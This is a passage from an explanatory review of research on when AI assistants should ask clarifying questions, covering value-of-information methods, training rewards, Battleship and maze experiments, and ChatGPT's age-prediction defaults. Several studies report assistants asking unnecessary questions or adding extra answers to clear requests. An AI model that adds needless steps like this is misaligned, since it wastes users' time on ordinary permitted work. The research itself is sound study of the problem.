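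Exact calculations are impossible for ordinary conversations, so Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues designed REVOIR, short for Rational Enquiry via Value-of-Information Reasoning, which uses a language model to estimate each part of the calculation. When it answers ambiguous questions, it goes through these steps on each turn:

1. The language model proposes five things the user might mean and scores each from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the conversation. Dividing each score by their total gives the belief.
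2. The model drafts an answer and scores it against each of the five intents. The average, weighted by the belief, is the value of answering now.
3. The model proposes five clarifying questions. For each question, it imagines how a user with each intent would reply, updates the belief, drafts a new answer and scores that.
4. REVOIR subtracts the cost to the user of reading the question and writing a reply. It asks the best question if the result is higher than the value of answering now.

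A message has no penalty up to a word limit, such as 100 words for the assistant and 50 for the user, beyond which the penalty rises with length. REVOIR looks only one question ahead, so it may skip a question that would be useful only in combination with a second one.

The belief in the first step may not be calibrated. REVOIR converts a language model's scores for how well each intent fits into percentages, so scores of 9 and 6 become 60% and 40%, but those scores aren't probabilities. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues measured how good the final answers and actions were, but didn't test the percentages.

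In their household test, an assistant based on Llama 3.1 70B prepares breakfast in a text simulation for a simulated user with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first. Some versions of REVOIR received other users' preferences as examples. The table shows the share of preferences that the finished breakfast satisfied. "Known users" are those whose preferences were among the examples or the training data.

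| Assistant | Known users | New users | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 28% | 29% | 0 |
| Fine-tuned to ask (Reflection-DPO) | 44% | 43% | 10 |
| Always asks | 52% | 51% | 22 |
| REVOIR, no examples | 52% | 50% | 2 |
| REVOIR, with examples | 59% | 56% | 2 |
| Already knows the preferences | 66% | 66% | 0 |

REVOIR with examples satisfied 13 to 15 percentage points more preferences than the fine-tuned assistant and asked about a fifth as many questions. It did so although it had to ask all its questions before it started cooking, while the other assistants could also ask during cooking. Even an assistant that knew the preferences left a third of them unsatisfied, so some failures come from planning the breakfast rather than from misjudging the user.

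A good representation of the user seems to matter at least as much as a good rule for when to ask. The results in the table come from a version that keeps a separate probability for each preference, such as "drinks coffee with milk". Another version used the same rule but assigned probabilities to a few complete sets of preferences. Without examples, it asked about as many questions but satisfied only 33 to 36% of preferences, no better than a standard prompting method.

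In tests on ambiguous factual questions with the small Llama 3.1 8B model, REVOIR's best correctness score was 0.553 out of 1, with an average of 5.6 clarifying questions. A version that maximizes information gain instead asked up to nine questions and never scored above 0.540, because it kept asking even when greater certainty wouldn't improve the answer. REVOIR's gains were modest, since answering immediately scored 0.495 and the standard prompting method scored 0.541 with an average of 3.8 questions.

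That method, *ReAct*, has the model write a short thought and then either ask or answer, without calculating a belief. Giving GPT-5.4 mini more time to reason under ReAct didn't consistently improve its answers, and above the "low" setting it asked very few questions. Other reasoning models showed a similar trend. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues suggest that the models use the extra reasoning to compose an answer rather than to consider whether they understood the request. REVOIR ran with reasoning off or at its minimum, so this finding concerns only ReAct.

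A model can also cover several readings in one answer instead of asking which one the user meant. Asked who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite listed the actors in several film and television versions. When it used more than minimal reasoning, its direct answers scored higher than any of the methods that asked questions. If a slightly longer answer serves every likely reading, the model should give the same answer whichever one the user meant, so asking adds nothing. But the scoring didn't penalize length, which may have favored this strategy, and the strategy doesn't work for actions such as canceling a booking, where the model has to act on one reading.

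### When acting first is cheaper

A user can often correct a mistake after the assistant has acted. In the example of the two bookings, suppose that a wrong cancellation does no harm if the user reports it, and that having to answer a question or correct a mistake reduces the value of the right result from 1 to 0.9. Asking first is then worth 0.9. Cancelling the table straight away is worth 0.97 on average, because the assistant is right 70% of the time and the result is still worth 0.9 when the user has to correct it. Acting first is better here because only three in ten users have to correct a mistake, whereas asking first makes every user answer a question.

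If a wrong cancellation also causes an unrecoverable loss of 5, acting first is worth −0.53 and the assistant should ask. At 70% confidence, acting first is better only if the combined loss from a mistake and its correction is less than 0.33. An assistant that is 95% sure would act first whenever that loss is less than 2, so overconfidence can still do damage even when users can correct mistakes.

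REVOIR accounts for possible corrections when it estimates the value of acting. With Llama 3.1 8B and the most generous word limits, it asked 5.6 questions per conversation when its first answer was final. When the simulated user could correct it, it asked 2.6 questions and received 1.3 corrections, and its answers were slightly better. With the tightest limits, its questions fell from 1.9 to 1.0, but questions and corrections together came to 2.2. For the version that maximizes information gain, questions fell only from 9.1 to 8.5 under the most generous limits. Claude Haiku 4.5 practically stopped asking questions under ReAct when corrections were possible, but it had asked few to begin with.

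These results may understate how often acting first is the better choice. People who read 89 of the conversations agreed with the simulated user's verdict on the final answer in 72 of them, but with only 8 of its 18 rejections, so real users might accept more answers without a correction. On the other hand, REVOIR estimates the chance of a correction as one minus the probability the assistant gives to the most likely intent. If the assistant is overconfident in that intent, the estimate will be too low.

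The user also has to notice a mistake to correct it, which is hard if the assistant has silently left out a warning. An assistant should count on a correction only when the user can see what it did and still has time to reverse it.

Users may not answer questions helpfully. The researchers made the simulated user brush off one question in five with replies such as "Just go with your best guess", which REVOIR's model of the user didn't include. REVOIR still gave the most correct answers in three of the four comparisons and was within 0.004 of the best in the other. Real users may be unhelpful in less predictable ways than these simulated ones.

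### When asking doesn't settle the matter

The assistant learns little from an answer that users have a reason to give whether or not it is true. Suppose that, when asked their date of birth, all adults and 80% of people under 18 would enter an adult's. Such an answer multiplies the odds that the user is an adult by only 1.25.

ChatGPT therefore uses a separate model to estimate whether an account belongs to someone under 18 (OpenAI, *Our approach to age prediction*, 2026). Besides the stated age, the model uses how long the account has existed, when the person is active and how they use ChatGPT over time. If OpenAI isn't confident about someone's age or lacks information, it applies the safer settings, which reduce exposure to content such as graphic violence and sexual role play. Since August 2026, these protections have been part of ChatGPT for Teens, which OpenAI is rolling out to every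 user it can identify as under 18 (Constantin, *ChatGPT for Teens*, 2026).

A default like this can be the right choice even when its assumption is false for most of the people it affects. Suppose, with invented numbers, that giving an adult the teen settings does 1 unit of harm and giving a teenager the adult settings does 20. The teen settings are then the better choice whenever the probability that the user is under 18 exceeds 1 in 21, or about 5%, so even someone who is 90% likely to be an adult would get them. The system can treat that user as a teenager without believing that they probably are one, so this isn't overconfidence. But it still needs calibrated probabilities. If it assigns a 2% probability of being under 18 to each user in a group where 10% are, it will wrongly leave the whole group with the adult settings.

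OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* explains that adults can correct the decision by verifying their age through an outside company, Persona, with a live selfie or an official identity document, depending on the country. OpenAI then stops predicting their age. This makes the default less of a burden on adults. It also suits the kind of mistake that is more likely to come to light, since an adult with the teen settings has a reason to complain, while a teenager with the adult settings usually doesn't.

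Verification is much more reliable than a typed date of birth, but it requires users to give up more privacy. OpenAI has called asking for identification a "privacy compromise for adults", though one it considers worthwhile. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults whom the system mistook for teenagers and who objected to handing over more personal details to prove their age. Asking only the people the system is unsure about spares most other adults this loss of privacy. How many adults are still asked depends on the system's error rate and the threshold, and OpenAI's account of age prediction includes neither.

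A safe default also helps only if its protections work. In October 2026, the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* rated the product an "unacceptable risk" after tests with more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch. ChatGPT still refused explicit sexual role play, but other protections failed, and some had got worse. Testers discussed suicidal thoughts and self-harm on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, and the parent received no alert. If the teen settings prevented only half of the harm in the invented example, they would be worth applying only above a 1 in 11 probability that the user is a teenager. Better age prediction would put more teenagers on those settings but wouldn't make the settings safer.

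## Do language models ask when they are unsure, and can they be taught to?

A model's questions are easiest to judge in a game where a computer can calculate each question's value. *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* (Grand, Pepe and colleagues, 2025) uses a cooperative version of Battleship. One player, the Captain, tries to sink four ships hidden on an 8×8 grid. On each turn, the Captain either shoots at a square or asks a yes-or-no question of the Spotter, who can see the whole board. The Captain can ask up to 15 questions and take up to 40 shots per game.

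### Asking about a hidden board

Spotters make mistakes, so the researchers assumed that one answer in ten is wrong. If the Captain thinks the true answer is yes with probability p, the question's expected information gain is

EIG = H(0.1 + 0.8p) − H(0.1)

where H(x) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability x. The first term is the Captain's uncertainty about what the Spotter will say, and the second is the part that comes from the Spotter's mistakes. A question is worth most, 0.53 bits, when yes and no are equally likely. At a 10% chance of a yes it is worth 0.21 bits, and if the Captain already knows the answer it is worth nothing.

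Forty-two people played 126 games in pairs. Three language models then played 54 games each as Captain, with GPT-5 as the Spotter. The score in the table runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of ship squares hit with the share of shots that were hits.

| Captain | Questions per game | Bits per question | Questions worth nothing | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 8.2 | 0.351 | 3% | 0.615 |
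| GPT-5 | 8.0 | 0.470 | 0.2% | 0.716 |
| GPT-4o | 14.1 | 0.296 | 15% | 0.450 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 14.9 | 0.242 | 19% | 0.367 |
| Program that never asks | 0 | – | – | 0.614 |

The average question from a person was as informative as one with a 20% chance of a yes. The equivalent was 32% for GPT-5 and 12% for Llama 4 Scout. The two weaker models asked nearly every question they were allowed, and Scout tended to use all of its questions at the start, so a model that asks a lot doesn't necessarily detect when it is uncertain.

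Asking questions helps only if the player can use the answers. The program in the last row always shoots at the square most likely to hold a ship, given the earlier shots. It did as well as people who asked eight questions, and far better than Scout did with 15.

Grand and colleagues tested this by giving the models a separate program that tracks a weighted sample of possible boards. After each answer, the program multiplies a board's weight by 0.9 if the board agrees with the answer and by 0.1 if it doesn't. The language model proposes the questions and translates each into code, which the program uses to calculate the probability of a yes. The program can then pick the most informative of up to ten proposed questions, pick the best square to shoot at, and decide whether to ask or shoot. It chooses to ask a question when the expected chance of a hit afterward, multiplied by 0.95, is higher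 than the current chance of a hit.

With all three additions, Scout's score rose from 0.367 to 0.764. It beat people in 82% of matched games and GPT-5 in 67%, at about 1% of GPT-5's cost. Better questions alone nearly doubled the information Scout got per question, to 0.469 bits, but raised its score only to 0.393. When Scout asked its own questions and the program chose the shots, the score was 0.685. Scout had been getting useful answers but failing to use them, much as the answer-trained flight model failed to use the information it had about the traveller. GPT-5 gained almost nothing from better questions or better shots.

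The method also raised success rates in a version of *Guess Who?* with 100 characters and eight questions, from 30% to 72% for Scout and from 62% to 90% for GPT-4o. But the rules of these games define all the possible boards or characters, while an assistant helping a shopper has no such list of possible goals.

### How often assistants ask in real use

In ordinary conversations, assistants have tended to ask too few questions. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (2025) examined logs from WildChat and Bing Chat and found that users asked 15.6 times more follow-up questions than the assistants did. In MultiWOZ, a set of human-to-human conversations, both sides asked for clarification at similar rates, and users rarely had to rephrase or correct anything. Part of the difference may come from the tasks, since MultiWOZ covers ones such as booking hotels, which need more details than most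 chatbot requests.

Coding agents have more reason to ask, because a wrong guess can waste hours of work. Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) warn in *Ambig-SWE* that agents can misuse tools and waste computation when they fill gaps with their own assumptions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers 500,000 sessions with its own coding agent, Claude Code. The agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. According to a summary by the software company Cosmic, it asked in 16.4% of turns on the most complex tasks, while users interrupted it in 7.1%.

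Anthropic takes this as a sign that Claude has "some calibration about its own uncertainty", but adds that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. Complex tasks probably also involve longer turns, which give an agent more chances to ask even if it is no better at noticing its own uncertainty. Many of Claude's stops also had little to do with what the user meant. Claude classified 13% of the stops as clarifying a vague request and 35% as offering a choice between approaches, which may also depend on the user's preferences. But it classified 21% as collecting test results or other diagnostic information, and 12% as getting passwords or access.

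A model can also ask many questions without asking about what is unclear. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) used conversations in which experts had marked phrases that left it unclear which place the speaker meant. Llama 2 13B asked 276 questions, none of them about those phrases. When prompted to reason step by step, it asked 303, one of them about a marked phrase. The people in the original conversations didn't ask about the phrases either. They acted on a guess, which may have been sensible if a wrong guess was easy to correct.

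Models may also notice an ambiguity without mentioning it. *What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Su and Cardie (2026) in which models often recognized that a question was ambiguous if asked about it directly, but otherwise just answered the question. The REVOIR tests showed that more reasoning doesn't reliably help.

### Paying a model for useful questions

A model that recognizes ambiguity but doesn't act on it might be trained to do so. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) developed CIGAsk, a method that gives a model two rewards in addition to the one for a correct answer. They trained small Qwen2.5 models, mainly on questions about financial tables. For instance, a user asks, "What was the operating loss carryforward amount?", and the table has one figure for 2018 and another for 2019.

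One extra reward is for how much the user's reply helps. A frozen copy of the model estimates the probability of the correct answer twice, once with the user's reply in the conversation and once with the reply deleted:

reward = log P(correct answer | with reply) − log P(correct answer | without reply)

In an invented example, the reply "as of December 31, 2019" raises the probability of the correct figure from 30% to 90%. The reward is then log 3, or about 1.1, before scaling. The question "Could you provide more context?" gets almost no reward if the user only repeats the request, as happened when an untrained model asked it. The copy has to be frozen because otherwise the grading would change as the model learns. When the researchers used the model being trained to grade its own questions, it asked about only 23% of ambiguous requests.

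The other reward depends on whether the model asks when it should. The model gains 0.3 for asking about a request that annotators labelled ambiguous, and loses 0.3 for not asking about one or for asking about a clear request. Answering a clear request directly earns no bonus. The table shows results for the 7-billion-parameter model, scored by how many words the final answer shares with the correct one.

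| Training | Asks if ambiguous | Asks if clear | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, but a prompt offers the choice (ReAct) | 33% | 41% | 0.48 |
| Imitating example conversations | 0% | 0% | 0.58 |
| Reward for correct answers only | 9% | 4% | 0.68 |
| Plus reward for useful replies | 17% | 4% | 0.74 |
| Plus reward for timing | 76% | 17% | 0.74 |
| Plus both (CIGAsk) | 87% | 26% | 0.80 |

With only a prompt, the model asked more often when the request was clear than when it was ambiguous. CIGAsk reversed this, but roughly six in ten of its questions would be unnecessary, because only about 16% of requests in this dataset are ambiguous. Out of 1,000 requests, the model would ask a question for about 140 of the 160 ambiguous ones and 218 of the 840 clear ones. The score doesn't account for the user's time. The reward for useful replies may partly explain the unnecessary questions, since a reply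 can make the correct answer more likely even when the request was already clear.

Outside finance, by contrast, the model asked for clarification on 9.4% of questions from NQ Open, a collection of real Google queries. Li and colleagues present this as healthy restraint, but the model was probably missing most of the ambiguous questions. By Min and colleagues' count, more than half of the test questions in Natural Questions, the source of NQ Open, are ambiguous.

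Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, trained a separate model to ask questions for tool-using agents that handled simulated customer requests to a shop or an airline. After each tool call, this 1.7-billion-parameter model read the result and decided whether to ask the customer something. Its reward was the rise in the log probability it gave to the customer's true goal, averaged over the words of the goal. Asking nothing earned zero, and a question that only added distraction earned a negative reward.

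Adding the questioner raised the average success rate across five agents from 23.6% to 27.3%, a gain of 3.7 percentage points. The questioner asked 1.2 questions per task, but total steps rose by only 0.3 because some agents wasted fewer steps on wrong attempts. An untrained 8-billion-parameter model asked 2.6 questions per task and slightly lowered the success rate. The average gives the 50 airline tasks as much weight as the 115 shop tasks. If every task counted equally, the gain would be about 2.6 points.

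The ablations suggest that the benefit comes from rewarding the change in probability. When Deng and colleagues rewarded only a high probability for the true goal after the reply, one agent succeeded 12.8% of the time, less than the 15.4% it achieved without asking questions. With the full reward, it succeeded 17.8% of the time. Rewarding questions that another model judged to be good gave 13.2%.

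That agent succeeded in only 18% of tasks even when the researchers told it everything the customer wanted, so asking the customer questions was unlikely to fix the other failures. Stronger agents gained more, with DeepSeek-V3.2's success rate rising from 33.3% to 39.7%.

### Answering every reading at once

An assistant can avoid asking by answering a request under each plausible interpretation and labelling the answers. Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to do this. If a user asks a film database to "show horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget", the model writes one query in which the budget applies to both genres and another in which it applies only to thrillers, and labels each with its interpretation.

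For ambiguous requests, the training reward was the share of valid answers that the model covered. For clear requests, the reward was lower if the model added unnecessary answers. Training required only lists of valid answers, not examples of good questions or interpretations. On ambiguous database requests, the trained model found every valid answer 74% of the time, compared with 18% for a far larger model (235 billion parameters) given only a prompt. On ambiguous questions about a passage of text, the figures were 61% and at most 50%. Three annotators checked 172 pairs of interpretations and answers, and judged that the two matched in about nine out of ten.

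The drawback is that people who ask clear questions get unnecessary answers. For clear questions about a passage, only 41% of the model's answers were correct on average, although the correct one was usually among them. That implies the model gave at least two answers to a typical question that needed one. For clear database requests, 75% were correct. Saparina and Lapata argue that extra interpretations are better than a silent wrong guess when safety is at stake. That is reasonable if the reader can spot the right one, but the reader has to do so without probabilities, because the list presents an interpretation with a 95% chance of being right the same way as one with a 5% chance.

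The model that lists readings also gave answers closer to the correct ones than did ACT, an earlier system that asks clarifying questions (83.0 against 75.1 on a scale of similarity in meaning). The two systems use different underlying models, so the comparison doesn't show that listing readings works better than asking.

### Does asking follow the model's own uncertainty?

CIGAsk learns when to ask from annotators' labels and does not explicitly estimate what the user wants. In the financial questions, a missing year is a strong clue that a request is ambiguous. A model could learn to ask whenever it sees no year, without estimating how likely each year is. This would explain why CIGAsk asked so rarely about Google queries, where other details are missing. Researchers could test this by giving the model the same request with and without an earlier message that mentions 2019. The earlier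 message should stop the model from asking if it asks because it is unsure, but not if it is reacting to the wording of the request.

A request can also be ambiguous to one model and clear to another. Tang and colleagues give the example "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 film. A model that has information about both films has to choose between them, but one that has information about only the 2016 film has a single answer and no indication that there is another.

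One method estimates which answers a model has available by testing whether it can reproduce them. The model lists possible answers, writes a precise question for each (such as "Who voiced the snake in the 2016 film?"), and then answers those questions afresh. An answer counts as available if the model reliably gives it again. The model should then ask for clarification if two or more answers are available, answer if one is, and decline if none is. The method recovered the available answers better than competing methods in 7 of 12 comparisons. Most existing methods for detecting ambiguity did little better than chance at predicting whether a question was ambiguous *to the model*, although earlier studies had found that they detect ambiguity in the question itself.

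This describes well what a model can do by itself, but it is less convincing as a rule for when to ask. A model that knows only the later film still gives the wrong answer to the user who meant the 1967 one. It may know that films are often remade, which is a reason for some doubt even if it can't name the other film. It could ask which version the user means and then look it up. As Tang and colleagues acknowledge, the method leaves out readings of a question that a model can recognize but not answer. Those may be the readings most worth asking about when an assistant has a search tool.

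Disagreement between models is another possible sign that a request is unclear. Yang, Zhao and Dou (2026), in *CLAIM*, collect answers to a request from several models, group them by meaning and calculate the entropy of the groups. High entropy suggests that the request needs clarifying, and they use this signal to train a single model to ask for clarification. But they found that models may disagree about a request that is answerable under reasonable assumptions, or agree on one that lacks essential information. If every model gives the American release date of the first Harry Potter film, for example, they agree only because they made the same assumption about the user. *CLAIM* therefore has another model judge whether the request is complete, and a further one settle any conflict.

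Sampling many answers from one model is no more reliable. In Saparina and Lapata's experiments, the samples didn't recover the different readings of an ambiguous request. When every sample gives the same answer, the model may have high confidence in one reading, or it may have missed the others.

### Users who always answer

Nearly all the training results depend on simulated users who cooperate. GPT-4o played the user for CIGAsk, with exact information about what the user wanted. Li and colleagues say that noisier replies and real people still need to be studied. Deng and colleagues made their simulated user reveal details only in reply to a specific and relevant question, because otherwise the model could have earned its reward with vague questions. Even this user had definite preferences and reported them truthfully, whereas many of the sweater shoppers had no preference about some features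 until they saw examples.

In Battleship games between people, Spotters gave the correct answer 92.5% of the time, and not every wrong answer was a mistake. One Captain asked whether the orange ship was vertical. It wasn't, but the Spotter said yes, and the Captain's next shot hit the green ship. Grand and colleagues call this benevolent lying. A program that took the answer literally would have become more confident that the orange ship was vertical.

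*Is That Clear?* (2026) points out that asking a question may also lead the user to check the answer less carefully, because the user may feel better understood after replying. If an assistant asks about the year and then reads the wrong row of the table, the user could be less likely to notice the error than if the assistant had never asked.

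## Should beliefs about the user be kept outside the language model?

Llama 4 Scout played Battleship far better when a separate program kept track of the possible boards and chose the shots. An assistant could use a similar *explicit* design, in which a program keeps a probability distribution over the user's possible goals. The language model suggests goals or estimates how likely the user's words would be given each goal. In the *learned* design, the network learns to track the goals itself, as the flight models did through Bayesian teaching.

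In *Position: agentic AI orchestration should be Bayes-consistent*, Papamarkou, Alquier and colleagues (2026) argue for leaving the language model as it is and putting explicit beliefs in the program that decides which tools to call and when to ask the user. They consider that making language models themselves fully Bayesian would take too much computation for now. They also point out that a model's probabilities for its next word are a poor guide to its uncertainty about a task, since those probabilities can be spread across different ways of phrasing the same answer.

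### Which red key?

Tan, Ying and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, describe an explicit design called CLIPS. In one of their problems, a person in a maze wants one of four gems and asks a robot for "the red key" when there are three. CLIPS decides what to do in five steps:

1. It gives every gem the same probability.
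2. For each gem, it plans how the person and the robot could reach it together. The softmax rule, with costs in place of utilities, then gives the probability of each of the person's moves. CLIPS considers a range of values for β instead of assuming one.
3. It works out which instructions someone with that plan might give, assuming that people mention only a few important steps. A language model estimates how likely the person's exact words would be for each instruction.
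4. It multiplies the prior by the likelihoods of the moves and the words, and rescales the results.
5. It picks the robot's action with the lowest expected cost, averaged over the gems according to their probabilities.

In this problem, CLIPS infers from the person's route that they want the yellow gem, and fetches the red key needed to reach it. When another person asks for one red key but needs two, it fetches both. When it can't tell which gem somebody wants, it may find an action that helps with several, such as unlocking a door that leads to two of them.

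Step 4 uses only the person's moves as evidence, although the plans in step 2 cover both the person and the robot. If CLIPS also used the robot's moves as evidence, and the robot had stood still so far, CLIPS would infer that the person wanted a gem they could reach without help.

The researchers compared CLIPS with 100 people, who each judged 15 of the 30 maze problems, and with GPT-4V, a leading model of the time that could interpret images.

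| | Probability of the right gem | Correlation with people's ratings of the goal | Correlation with people's choice of help |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| CLIPS, words only | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| CLIPS, moves only | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| People | 0.67 | – | – |
| GPT-4V | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.11 |

GPT-4V did little better than guessing, which would score 0.25, but it is an old model and saw only a still image, while people saw an animation. The comparison between versions of CLIPS is more useful because it shows that neither the words nor the moves were enough alone.

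A score of 0.74 isn't necessarily too low, since some problems leave several gems equally likely. An assistant that splits its belief evenly between two gems should average 0.5 on the right one. If it gives one gem 90% and another 10%, it should average 0.82 (0.9² + 0.1²). Comparing CLIPS's score with the average expected from its beliefs would show whether it was overconfident.

CLIPS can't ask questions because it chooses actions as if its uncertainty about the goal would soon disappear. It also has to check every goal on a list written in advance. That works for the four gems in one test or the 6 to 12 household tasks in another, but a shopper could want almost anything.

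### Goals that nobody listed

A language model can write the list of hypotheses instead. In *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham (2025) had GPT-4o propose 20 hypotheses about a person's taste in food. The model estimated how likely each possible action would be under each hypothesis, and a program applied Bayes' rule to what the person did.

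One of their tests resembles the food-truck experiment. Someone walks past an open Chinese restaurant towards a Japanese one, finds it closed, and goes back to eat Chinese food. This method assigned a probability of 48% to the hypothesis that the person likes Japanese food best, Chinese second and Mexican third, while GPT-4o assigned it 1% when asked directly for the probabilities.

The method also helps when a choice reveals little. In another test, Alice likes Thai and Indian food but eats something else on three out of four occasions, for example because she is ill or nothing she likes is available. The method assigned a 37% probability to her true preferences. The model without it assigned them only 5%, and assigned 62% to her liking plain or comforting food, because it treated choices that Alice was more or less forced to make as signs of what she likes.

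In *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025) let the list of possible goals change during the conversation. A user who starts with "buy cake ingredients" may later ask for a vanilla cake for 12 people and then add that it can't contain dairy. After each exchange, a language model proposes new goals and removes unlikely ones. It also compares sets of goals in pairs, judging which set is more likely given the conversation, and the system ranks the sets by how often they win.

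Ma and colleagues tested the ranking separately with 30 multiple-choice questions. When the list of candidates included the right answer, comparing pairs of candidates found it every time, while asking a model directly for the most likely candidate found it 59 to 63% of the time. When the model wrote the candidates itself, comparing pairs was right only 33% of the time, probably because most of the lists didn't include the right answer.

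A program that assigns probabilities to a list of possible user goals will be overconfident if the list may be incomplete, because the probabilities still sum to one. Suppose its lists include the user's goal 60% of the time. If the program gives one goal 95%, and that would be right if the list were complete, the goal is only 57% likely. The program could reserve some probability for "none of these", but its developers would have to measure how often its lists omit the user's goal.

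Doing without a list didn't help in this test, where a model that answered the questions directly was right 37% of the time. If a model doesn't generate the right possibility, either design will miss it, but an explicit list lets the user or a developer see what is missing.

### Training a model to carry the belief

Li, Chang and Garcia (2026), in *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe*, trained Llama 3.1 8B to imitate a Bayesian program. The program asks whichever question has the highest expected information gain and updates its belief after each answer. The belief is *variational*, which means that the program approximates the exact posterior with a simpler distribution that is easy to update. The model learned from several thousand of the program's games in each of three tasks:

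- In the circuit task, three hidden logic circuits produce 24 output bits between them. The player can ask for 18 and has to work out the rest.
- In the film task, a simulated user gives hidden weights to eight features of a film. The player asks the user to compare ten pairs of films, then recommends one of 40 others.
- In the word task, the player looks for one of 40 five-letter words and learns after each guess which letters are right.

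Some versions of the model learned only the program's questions and answers. Others also learned to write out its belief before each move.

| | Untrained | Questions and answers only | Also writes the belief | Bayesian program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three circuits right | 0% | 92% | 93% | 100% |
| Best film recommended | 3% | 9% | 35% | 41% |
| Average guesses per word | 32.0 | 19.2 | 3.4 | 2.3 |

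Writing out the belief made little difference for circuits, where the replies already contain most of the answer. It helped a lot with films, because the player has to estimate eight weights from ten comparisons and then score 40 films. The version that learned only questions and answers did no better with films when it was given the program's questions and the user's replies to them. But an ideal reader given the replies to that version's own questions would have picked the best film 31% of the time, so the model, like Scout in Battleship, had collected useful information and failed to use it.

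The skill didn't carry over to new kinds of task. When Li and colleagues trained a model on two of the tasks and tested it on the third, it did about as badly as the untrained model. In the circuit task, its questions contained enough information to identify the circuits in only 5% of games, compared with 46% for the untrained model. Bayesian teaching did carry over from flights to hotels, but those two tasks have the same structure. Li and colleagues leave open whether training on a wider range of tasks would help. They also trained each version only once, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

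Training the model required a Bayesian program, complete with a list of hypotheses and their likelihoods. This weakens the case for the learned design, whose main attraction is that it might work where nobody can write such a program. Where the program exists, it also needs less computing power. It played one round of the film task in about three seconds on an ordinary processor, while the model that wrote out its belief took two minutes on a data-centre chip. The program also found the best film more often. A language model can interpret messages that don't follow a fixed format, but these tasks didn't test that.

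### Errors in the likelihoods

Moving Bayes' rule into a program prevents arithmetic mistakes. *From Prompts to Posteriors* found that every language model it tested, when run without reasoning, ended up giving the right hypothesis over 30 percentage points less probability than an ideal Bayesian agent did. Gelpí and colleagues found that some smaller models did much better when a program calculated the posterior from the models' likelihoods. This made no difference for GPT-4o, and models have improved since, so preventing arithmetic mistakes is becoming a weaker reason to keep beliefs about the user outside the language model.

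The likelihoods are a bigger problem, since they will be too extreme if the language model overrates people's rationality. CLIPS avoids part of this problem by getting the likelihoods of the person's moves from planning, with a β that the developers can adjust. Gelpí and colleagues' method gets these likelihoods directly from the language model, so it has no β.

Many explicit systems don't use real likelihoods. REVOIR has a model score how well each intent fits, then converts the scores to percentages. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) has a model judge how typical an observation would be under each hypothesis, which its authors consider more natural for a language model than giving a probability. They acknowledge that these scores only stand in for likelihoods. Ma and colleagues' win rates aren't probabilities either. If one goal is 51% likely and another 49%,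 a model that always picks the more likely goal gives that goal a win rate of 100%.

An explicit system can also count the same evidence more than once. *Uncertainty as a Planning Signal* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a shopping and film assistant that keeps a probability for each of 300 items. After each reply, it multiplies an item's probability by its description's similarity to the whole conversation so far, including the parts already counted. Suppose one item has a similarity of 0.6 and another 0.5, and nothing the user adds distinguishes them. By the method's formulas, the odds in favour of the first item still rise from 1.1 at the start to 2.3 after four replies.

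With a small language model, the assistant still found the right item within five turns in 82 to 90% of conversations with simulated users, compared with 33 to 42% for the same language model on its own. A belief can therefore help the assistant choose useful questions even if it is a poor measure of how sure the assistant should be.

Papamarkou and colleagues accept that likelihoods may be wrong and that evidence may overlap. They recommend checking the beliefs against real outcomes and *tempering* the likelihoods, which means raising them to a power below one. Suppose a user makes the same point three times, and each time the program treats it as nine times as likely under one goal as under another. If the goals started out equally likely, the odds are now 729 to 1. A power of one third reduces them to 9 to 1, which is right if the repetitions added nothing. But if the three remarks were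 independent, 729 to 1 was correct, and tempering discards valid evidence.

Training a network doesn't avoid these errors, because the network learns from a program that makes the same kinds of assumptions. Correcting β takes one edit in a program but requires retraining a network. One argument for the learned design is that imitation sometimes reduces the effect of a bad assumption. The flight models, for instance, performed better with real travellers than the Bayesian Assistant they were trained to imitate.

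### What each design costs, and what it lets people see

An explicit belief can require many calls to a language model. The method of Gelpí and colleagues makes a separate call for each hypothesis at every step, so 20 hypotheses take 20 calls per step. Ma and colleagues' ranking might compare every pair of goals, which would take 190 calls for 20 goals. Ling and colleagues reduce the computation by simulating future conversations with a simple program that looks up each item's features. A learned belief takes more computation to train, but reading it out of the activations adds little to each conversation. Having the model write it out is slower, as the film task shows.

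An explicit list of goals has the advantage of being easy to read. A user who sees "no dairy" listed at 40% probability can correct it. Ma and colleagues gave their system high scores for interpretability, but the scoring penalized any system that didn't display its goals, so the comparison was bound to favour theirs. At least one version of their system matched or beat assistants that had only the conversation or a summary of it at completing tasks.

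A belief that a trained model writes out is just as readable, but it may leave out the uncertainty. In the film task, the model writes only its average estimate of each weight. An estimate of 0.45 could mean that the user's weight is almost certainly 0.45, or that the model has no information about it, since every estimate starts at 0.45. In the circuit task, the model writes a probability for each bit, and its final probabilities were within 0.005 of the exact posterior on average. These were easier to get right, though, because the replies had nearly always determined every bit by then.

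Written beliefs can also go wrong without warning. In seven of 400 word games, the model crossed the secret word off its list and then repeated a wrong guess until it ran out of attempts. The program it learned from never makes this mistake, so the model had no examples of how to recover from it.

### Can the language model ignore the belief?

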